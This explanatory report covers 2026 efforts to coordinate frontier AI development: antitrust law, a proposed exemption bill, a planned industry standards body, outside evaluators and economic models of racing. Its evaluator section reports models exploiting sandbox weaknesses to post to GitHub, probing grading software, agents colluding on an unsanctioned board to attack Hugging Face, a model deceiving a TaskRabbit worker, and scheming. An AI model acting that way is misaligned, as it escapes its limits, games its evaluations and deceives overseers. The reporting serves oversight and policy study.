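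Even a small loss per subscriber could add up, however. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and a delay makes the service worth 5% less for three months, the loss is $3, or $9 once tripled. With 20 million subscribers, the total would be $180 million, and a court could make any one of the companies pay all of it.

Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, also argued that private agreements between profit-making companies would make AI more dangerous. This resembles Karpf's objection to letting the labs set their own pace. But if the suit succeeded, it would stop the labs from restraining one another without putting a public authority in charge, and the competitive pressure would remain.

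When Huamani reported on the suit the next day, the companies had not responded, and no court had considered whether the alleged agreement existed. Whether or not the suit succeeded, lawyers inside the labs could now cite it when advising colleagues not to call a competitor.

### Possible remedies

Some lawyers think no change is necessary. Evan Miller, of the law firm Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Several of the Chamber of Commerce's experts agreed, and one recommended using a standards organisation. They are probably right about incident reports and shared tests. But a lab's lawyers must advise it before any judge has ruled, and according to an article in Lawfare, "the mere perception" that enforcers might act can deter a cautious company.

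Government guidance could reduce that fear without a new law. The Department of Justice and the FTC published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. The old guidelines included a "safety zone" for joint research if at least three other independent groups were doing comparable work. Felstead thinks such a test would not help frontier labs much because there are so few of them. He proposes new guidelines in which the agencies either describe which AI safety projects are safe from enforcement or commit to judging such projects by the rule of reason.

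A lab can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter on a specific plan. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. Declining to answer would leave the labs more nervous than before, and a favourable letter does not bind the department in future. Just Security adds that the process often takes months, which is too long for a newly discovered vulnerability.

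Guidance was the most popular option among the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption. They pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards, and that agencies can correct poor guidance more easily than Congress can correct a poor law. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the experts and published their answers without names, so the answers are informed opinions rather than a survey of the profession. However well drafted, guidance only describes what federal agencies intend to do, and private citizens can also sue, as the subscribers did.

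Cybersecurity followed this path a decade earlier. In 2014 the two agencies declared that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Some uncertainty remained, so Congress passed an exemption in 2015. Just Security argues that the exemption made the law far clearer, though it may not have changed much about what was legal.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar bill for AI on 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) shows a House version from the same day, with nine co-sponsors from both parties. A June proposal, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate delays. The July bill also covers agreements to delay.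 Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), the exemption would work as follows:

1. It applies only to listed risks. These include help with biological or cyber weapons, theft of models by hostile states, loss of control over an AI system, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes such harms likely.
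2. Companies may share information and assistance about these risks without telling the government first.
3. Companies may also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. Before they start, they must notify the Department of Justice in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.
4. If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did had any other purpose.
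5. The department can still ask a court to stop an agreement that is likely to increase the risks overall.

The exemption would be easiest to use for a short delay with a definite cause. If three companies discovered that their new models could hack into power stations, they could notify the department and hold the models back until they had working safeguards. A general limit on the pace of AI development would be harder to justify, though the clause on self-improvement might cover one. The single-purpose requirement could also cause trouble, because delaying an expensive training run saves a lab money, and a plaintiff would argue that this was a second purpose.

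The bill also has weaknesses for the public. Companies must notify the department but do not need its approval, and the department must keep the notices secret, so customers and smaller developers might not know that an agreement existed. Felstead's more cautious proposal would amend the 1993 research law to cover pauses agreed through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Courts would still weigh each pause under the rule of reason. Labs would have less certainty than under the Senate bill, and outsiders would have a better chance to object.

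The fourth option is for the government to set the limits. A company that slows down because the law requires it has made no agreement with anyone, so it needs no exemption. The law also binds rivals that would have refused to sign an agreement. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this option, arguing that developers had already shown they would not put safety first by themselves. Officials would have to decide what pace is safe. Amodei's critics may prefer that to leaving the decision to him, but the officials would depend on the labs for much of the evidence.

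Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers an option between regulation and a private pact. It lets the president arrange voluntary agreements between companies for the national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. A slowdown arranged this way would need the president's support but not a vote in Congress.

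## 2026: Plans for a standards body and outside evaluators

In 2026 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a common standards body, and OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Whether labs agree on a slower pace or a government imposes one, somebody has to write the rules and check that the labs follow them. Labs could check one another, but each would have to show unfinished products to its competitors.

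### Hassabis's proposal

The idea became more urgent in June, when the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call".

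On 14 July Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that makes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and licenses their staff. Its members' fees pay for it and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. The AI version would work like this:

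1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model. Models below them, such as those from most start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. A lab submits its frontier model up to 30 days before release. At first this is voluntary.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Government laboratories help where national security is involved.
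4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model must pass them before anyone can release it in the United States.

Labs would advise on the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so developers could not train a model to pass them. Hassabis also wanted it to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger became serious enough, a role much like that of the neutral third party Bostrom had suggested in 2017.

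Altman and Musk both called the proposal thoughtful, and Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?* Amodei wanted a stricter agency, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to the Federal Aviation Administration because it could block releases from the day it began operating. Under Hassabis's plan, a lab could ignore a bad result as long as the tests remained voluntary. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted a precise plan for making the system compulsory.

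### From a public body to a private one

For a few weeks it looked as if the government might create the body itself. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up a plan for a standards body under the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing it. Officials then drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

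Two companies outside the plan had opposed it. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised Trump against the idea. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the technology site The Information, that Nvidia's Jensen Huang also objected publicly. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

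OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the new body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By early December they had not announced a launch.

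The authority would set standards for outside testing before release and for reporting safety incidents, spell out what labs must do to keep their existing voluntary commitments, and decide who is qualified to audit the labs. It would do more than the Frontier Model Forum, which mainly publishes guidance and passes on warnings. The planners had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some planners doubted that it had the resources to do all of it.

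The people being considered to lead the authority included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised Trump on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who had been Joe Biden's science adviser, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. According to 李, the planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. Christiano knows the technical problems as well as almost anyone, but he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so appointing him would make it easy for critics to argue that the authority was too close to the labs.

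### What makes FINRA work

FINRA has power over brokers because a firm that trades securities for the public generally has to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules, and expulsion usually ends the firm's business with the public. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

| | Do companies have to take part? | Penalties | Supervisor |
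|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Yes | Fines, suspension, expulsion | SEC |
| Hassabis's proposal | Not at first | Eventually, no release in the US for a model that fails | US government |
| The planned authority | No | None announced | None |

The three columns depend on one another. Suppose the authority's certificate brings a lab $300 million of extra business a year, and the authority orders a delay that would cost the lab $1 billion. If membership is voluntary, the lab can save money by leaving. A private body can write penalties into its contracts with members, but it can't sustain a penalty that costs a member more than leaving would. A broker can't leave in the same way without giving up most of its work.

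Supervision also makes the penalties easier to defend in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private organisation may not exercise that much government power alone. An AI authority without a supervising agency would have no government power. If it punished a member by keeping a product off the market, it would also face the antitrust problems described above.

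Hassabis had a good reason to begin with voluntary tests. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Models soon outgrow the tests, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. A flawed compulsory test could block safe models and let dangerous ones through. But Hassabis expected the voluntary stage to lead to a legal requirement, which the private authority has no power to create. Even if it developed good tests, it would still depend on Congress or a regulator to make them compulsory.

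Until then, others could put pressure on the labs. An insurer might charge more to cover a model without a certificate, or a government department might refuse to buy it. 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* describes the planned standards as voluntary, but labs can find a voluntary standard hard to refuse if large customers insist on it.

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September takes a different approach to checking. The document, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", carries the signatures of Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Huang. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes it at length. It declares that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and sets out four layers of control and audit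 for each of them:

1. Internal controls watch what models can do and how they behave during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
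4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

In the third layer, outsiders check only whether a company's controls work as the company intended. Suppose a lab designs its monitoring to raise an alarm within a day, and the alarm comes after 20 hours. The control has worked as intended, even though an AI agent might need only an hour to break into another company's network. To fail that lab, an auditor would need a common standard for how fast an alarm should be. The accord does not include one, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. This at least commits Meta and Nvidia to discussing the subject with the three labs whose plan their leaders had opposed.

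Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Basu reports that Amodei told journalists the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

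The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers, and has often done so over false promises about privacy. A lab that publicly claimed to have an outside auditor but had none would risk such a suit, though a lab that had hired a lenient auditor would be much harder to catch.

### Evaluators inside the labs

A test before release shows what one version of a model did under the conditions the testers tried. An embedded evaluator, of the kind Amodei promised to admit in September, could also read incident records, talk to staff and look at models the company uses but does not sell.

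This difference matters because several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened inside labs. In July OpenAI described an unreleased model that had received conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment. One instruction was to use GitHub, but the model was in a sandbox that blocked the wider internet. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. In another case it looked for a way into the software that graded its work, to see other models' answers.

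A review in the last 30 days before launch may come too late for a model that the lab already uses internally. If a lab uses a model for four months before release, three of those months pass before the review begins. Evaluators who work inside the lab can also watch models do ordinary jobs, which helps because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

METR, the best-known candidate for this role, began by testing models before release. It started as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, led the team, which became METR at the end of 2023. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, the team tested whether early versions could copy themselves, acquire money and computing power, and avoid being shut down. The model could not do this, although in one exercise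 it got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. The testers could not give the model extra training, which might have revealed more abilities, and they did not see the final version.

Access has since improved. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it could read some of the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about the model's training. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. The same year, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to use it, even internally. Anthropic published that advice and said it had fixed the problem before release. Apollo couldn't enforce its advice, and it influenced the outcome only because Anthropic chose to let it test an unfinished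 model.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Testing a finished model could not have revealed this. However, METR investigated only after the attack, whereas an embedded evaluator might notice the message board before an attack began.

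Nguyen and colleagues describe most of evaluators' current access to models as a favour that companies grant one release at a time. An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing finding may not see the next model. Nguyen and colleagues want multi-year agreements that tie a lab's funding of evaluation to access, including to its internal models, so that the lab can't quietly withdraw either.

### The OpenAI dismissals

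An embedded evaluator also depends on employees willing to talk. On 9 October, less than a month after Altman promised to admit such evaluators, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led work on the 2025 paper that urged labs to keep their models' reasoning readable.

OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were dismissed. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was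 the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what information was involved and what the researchers had permission to share. The accounts may describe the same conduct, if OpenAI objected to something the researchers told METR. Labs should protect some secrets, such as customers' data and unfixed security flaws. But if every conversation with an evaluator needs a manager's approval, the evaluator will mostly hear what managers want to tell it.

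The effect on other employees could be large, whoever is right. Suppose 20 people at a lab know about a problem, and each has an independent 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has an 88% chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 2%, the evaluator's chance falls to 33%.

Amodei used banks as his comparison for embedded evaluators, and American law forbids a bank to dismiss an employee for telling a federal banking regulator about a possible violation. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report serious dangers to officials or to responsible people within the company, but it does not cover conversations with a private evaluator such as METR. A lab could fill part of this gap with a contract that specified in advance what evaluators may ask, what staff may answer and who decides when they disagree. A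 law requiring embedded evaluators, which Amodei has proposed, could do the same for every lab.

### Who pays, and who is left out

Critics of the planned authority expect it to serve the companies that fund it. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to avoid this problem by having more public members than industry members on its board, and Hassabis told Axios that he also wanted a majority of independent members. That may not be enough, because public members can gradually acquire their own interests in the industry.

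FINRA's record gives the critics some support. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, then its largest penalty. A lab with revenue of $50 billion a year would take in that much in about 12 hours. Kahn also cites a consultancy, SLCG, which found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved FINRA's "restricted" label for high-risk firms. FINRA had applied the label to none in the scheme's first year. SLCG works for lawyers who bring securities cases, so it has a reason to look for failures.

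Hassabis answers that good testing needs large amounts of computing power and some of the best technical people in the world, and that industry is the most likely source of the money. A public body can lack independence as well as money. The director of the government's own testing centre, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already dropped its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic.

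Nguyen and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that industry can safely fund part of it. Only money from outside the industry would fund the people who decide what "safe" means. The labs would pay for shared testing equipment, and established institutions such as RAND, a research organisation with experience of secret work, would run the tests. This would make it harder for a lab to use its funding to get a lenient standard. Anyone with early access to every lab's models would still be an obvious target for spies.

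The other main complaint is that the largest labs would be writing rules for their competitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to those labs writing them. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller labs had a similar grievance in August, when the White House agreed a voluntary testing framework with the big companies and kept the rules private.

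Hassabis had offered open-source developers seats on the board and exempted models below the frontier. Both would help, but even a neutral test could be harder on developers who let anyone download their models. A company that sells access to a model can fix a dangerous fault after release, but a developer can't recall downloaded copies, and users can train the safeguards out of them. If the authority judged a model together with its safeguards, closed models would have an advantage that partly reflected a real difference in risk.

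The plan reported in September would leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round of assessments unless their models became capable enough to qualify. They would avoid testing for a while, but the three founders could settle the rules before they joined. The plan would also leave a gap in protection. Hassabis told Axios that open-source models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months. Giving those developers a vote before their models reach the threshold would answer much of Gomez's complaint and make them more likely to accept the tests later.

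Even a compulsory American test would apply only to models intended for release in the United States. It would cover foreign companies with American customers, but not a government that built a powerful model for its own army.

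## 2026: Would rivals keep to a limit, and how would it be measured?

Even if the labs had an auditor they trusted and the law let them agree on a slower pace, each might still gain by breaking the agreement. Two economic models from autumn 2026 are about when companies that care only about profit would hold back. That depends partly on how soon a lab would notice a rival speeding up, so the labs also need a way to measure one another's progress. OpenAI proposed one in November, and Anthropic replied with objections.

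### A safety threshold that moves

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast its capability grows, from zero (pausing) to full speed (racing). A safety threshold, representing how capable an AI the world can handle, rises steadily but more slowly than a racing firm's capability. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

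A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Some invented figures show how the choice works:

- Racing adds 20 points a year to a firm's profit growth, and a rival's racing takes away 10, so profits grow by 10% a year if both race.
- The threshold rises at half of full speed. If both firms keep level with it, which is pacing, profits grow by 5% a year.
- The risk of disaster above the threshold is 7% a year.
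- The firms discount future profits by 15% a year.

Racing forever is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + 0.07), or about 8.3 times a firm's current annual profit. Pacing forever is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times, so both firms would prefer to pace.

Whether they do depends on the risk. With these figures, racing together brings 5 points more growth than pacing together, so pacing can last only if the risk is at least 5% a year. Between 5% and 10%, both pacing and racing are stable, as in the stag hunt described at the start. A firm whose rival will race whatever it does is better off racing too, because it would lose 10 points of growth by slowing to the threshold. Above 10%, racing is no longer stable, because even a leader whose rival will keep racing gains by slowing down for a while.

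At a 4% annual risk of disaster, both firms in the model would rather race, so neither needs reassurance about the other. Over a decade, that risk adds up to about a one-in-three chance of disaster. The firms count only their own lost profits, so people outside them could have good reason to want a slower pace even if neither firm does.

### Why a late pause may fail

A pause leaves existing AI above the threshold, so the danger continues until safety catches up. Suppose two tied firms are six months of full-speed work above the threshold. If both pause, the threshold takes 12 months to reach their level. Meanwhile, their profits stop growing and the 7% annual risk continues.

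The further the firms are above the threshold, the longer they have to wait and the less likely they are to survive until it is safe. With the figures above, a pause is worthwhile if it lasts no more than about 20 months, which means the firms are at most about 10 months of full-speed work above the threshold. Beyond that point, they do better by racing and earning what they can before a disaster. Labs that wait for clear evidence of danger before agreeing to pause might therefore find that pausing is no longer in their interest.

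The pacing arrangement places a greater burden on a firm that is ahead. The follower races until it catches up, while the leader chooses when to stop and wait. The leader may race a little longer first, or never stop if safety is too far behind. When it stops, it gives up its lead, as American labs fear would happen with China.

### Keeping an agreement without a contract

Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a race can keep firms pacing without a contract. Each firm paces for as long as it sees the other pacing, and if either breaks away, both race forever. In the middle range of risk, this threat is credible because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races. Permanent pacing is then sustainable if and only if each firm would always rather pace forever than race forever.

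Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold rose at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the firms would give up less growth by pacing, and the lowest risk at which pacing could last would fall from 5% to 2% a year. But for some parameter values, the firms earn more by taking turns running ahead of the threshold than by staying level with it, so an arrangement that holds without a contract is not always the safest one available.

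The threat also works only if a firm notices cheating in time. When capabilities stay secret until a product is released, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. The table shows how long capabilities can stay secret before pacing fails, calculated from the formula in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and the figures above.

| Annual risk above the threshold | Longest secrecy that pacing survives |
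|---|---|
| 5.1% | About 2½ months |
| 5.5% | About 1 year |
| 7% | About 4¾ years |

A lab that uses a model internally for four months before releasing it would break the agreement only at the lowest of these risks. Embedded evaluators could shorten the period of secrecy by reporting on unreleased models.

The model leaves out disagreement about the danger, which is one of the hardest problems. Its firms know the risk and where the safety threshold is, but real developers have disagreed about both since the 2000s. If one lab put the risk at 7% and its rival put it at 4%, the rival would race, and monitoring would not change its mind.

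### A prize and a shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan asks how much faster competing labs advance than they would under a common rule. In the paper's model, three labs are in a "takeoff" period, which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capabilities research.

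Two forces make the labs go faster than they would if they decided together:

1. The commercial prize. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to lead the market. With a one-year head start over two level rivals, its chance of winning is 55% instead of a third. If all three labs finish a year earlier, nobody's chance improves.
2. The shared hazard. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three, but a lab deciding how fast to go counts only its own loss. It therefore ignores two thirds of the expected harm to the industry from its own speed.

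Delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime. In the model, a year of that research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by nearly two thirds. But delay also exposes people for longer to AI models that are already dangerous.

Gan sums the hazard over the whole takeoff to get a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. In the baseline race *H* is about 1.39, or a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month's delay if it lowers *H* by at least 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving their profits a month later. A racing lab accepts the same delay only if it lowers *H* by about 0.083, 33 times as much. The prize accounts for 0.075 of this, and the share of the hazard that the lab ignores for 0.005.

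The next table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both of the forces.

| Forces at work | Computing power spent on capabilities research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Prize and ignored hazard (racing) | 50% | 75% |
| Prize only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Ignored hazard only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 5.8% |

Going from racing to a common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the prize accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%, if Gan does it first, but only 39% if Gan does it second, for an average of 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the harm needs only a third of the gain to justify going faster.

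### Spending on safety without slowing down

Gan also asks what would happen if every lab had to spend more of its computing power on safety.

| Share every lab spends on safety | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (baseline) | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In the model, a fivefold increase in the share of computing power used for safety, to 25%, leaves a racing industry with a 53.6% chance of catastrophe, partly because the labs also race faster. They raise the share for research from 50% to 75%, which leaves no computing power for customers. Real labs need the income from customers, so they would probably not go that far, and the model may understate how much a safety requirement would help. The result is still a reason to doubt that audits of safety measures, such as those in the White House accord, would slow the labs down.

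A single careful lab also reduces the risk much less than a rule for everyone. If one lab cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction if all three followed the rule.

Gan finds that ideal openness would work as well as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry. Bostrom had worried that openness would make races closer and more dangerous. Both can be right, because Bostrom was considering developers who could still pull ahead through data and computing power. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

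### What these numbers depend on

None of these percentages is a forecast. Gan took the 75% risk and an 18-month takeoff from a worked example by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. Gan added the assumption that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and set the pull of the prize at the level that would make them do so. The prize's large role is therefore partly a result of how Gan set it.

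Other assumptions give very different results. If the prize depended half as strongly on arriving early, racing would carry a 49% risk. If the full-speed risk were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would lower it to 3.8%, and the prize would explain 44% of the gap on average. If takeoff took less than about 13 months, labs would not settle on spending half their computing power on research, however strong the competition.

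The benefit of delay also depends on how much safety researchers learn during it. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If researchers learned nothing during a delay, a common rule would not slow the labs.

The common rule is also extreme, because it stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best rule leaves a 47% risk. American labs could gain about that much time without China's cooperation, if Amodei is right that their lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The risk rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four, as it usually did in the 2013 race model.

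In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can last without a contract. The results differ mainly because Gan's labs each choose a research share once and cannot react to one another, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can retaliate. A voluntary limit is therefore more plausible if labs can see what their rivals are doing.

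### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose it gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 the first time, 1/4 the second and 1/8 the third. These multiply to 1/64, the same as three probabilities of 1/4. The perplexity is therefore 4, meaning that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of the perplexity, called the loss, which here is about 1.39. A lower perplexity or loss means the model predicts the text better.

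OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on this test and that OpenAI's latest models have scored below 0.8. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. Small changes in loss can therefore accompany large changes in what models can do.

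The loss has also started to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current ways of checking models to become less reliable. Releasing the figures had a drawback, because they show competitors where OpenAI stands. In the 2013 race model, knowing where others stand could make rivals less careful, but without that knowledge they cannot tell whether anyone is keeping to a limit.

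### OpenAI's proposed limits

Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. They would agree in advance on a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning, and set the next limit once they reached it.

Eight days later Altman and Brockman extended the idea to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so that they keep control over their own future. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence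 to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's argument that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

These limits resemble the rising threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They would also correct a weakness of the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own thresholds. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a common limit tied to a monitoring milestone could stop a lab. But until the labs choose a number, they have made no promise that anyone could check.

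### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

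First, loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. It describes a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report by oaoage, lists some of those scores.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
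|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them came from later training and from models that reason before answering.

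The index is Anthropic's own, so OpenAI might not accept its results. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pretraining could miss progress made by other methods.

Second, a lab could change its score without changing much else, for instance by adjusting its training or the format of the test. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path".

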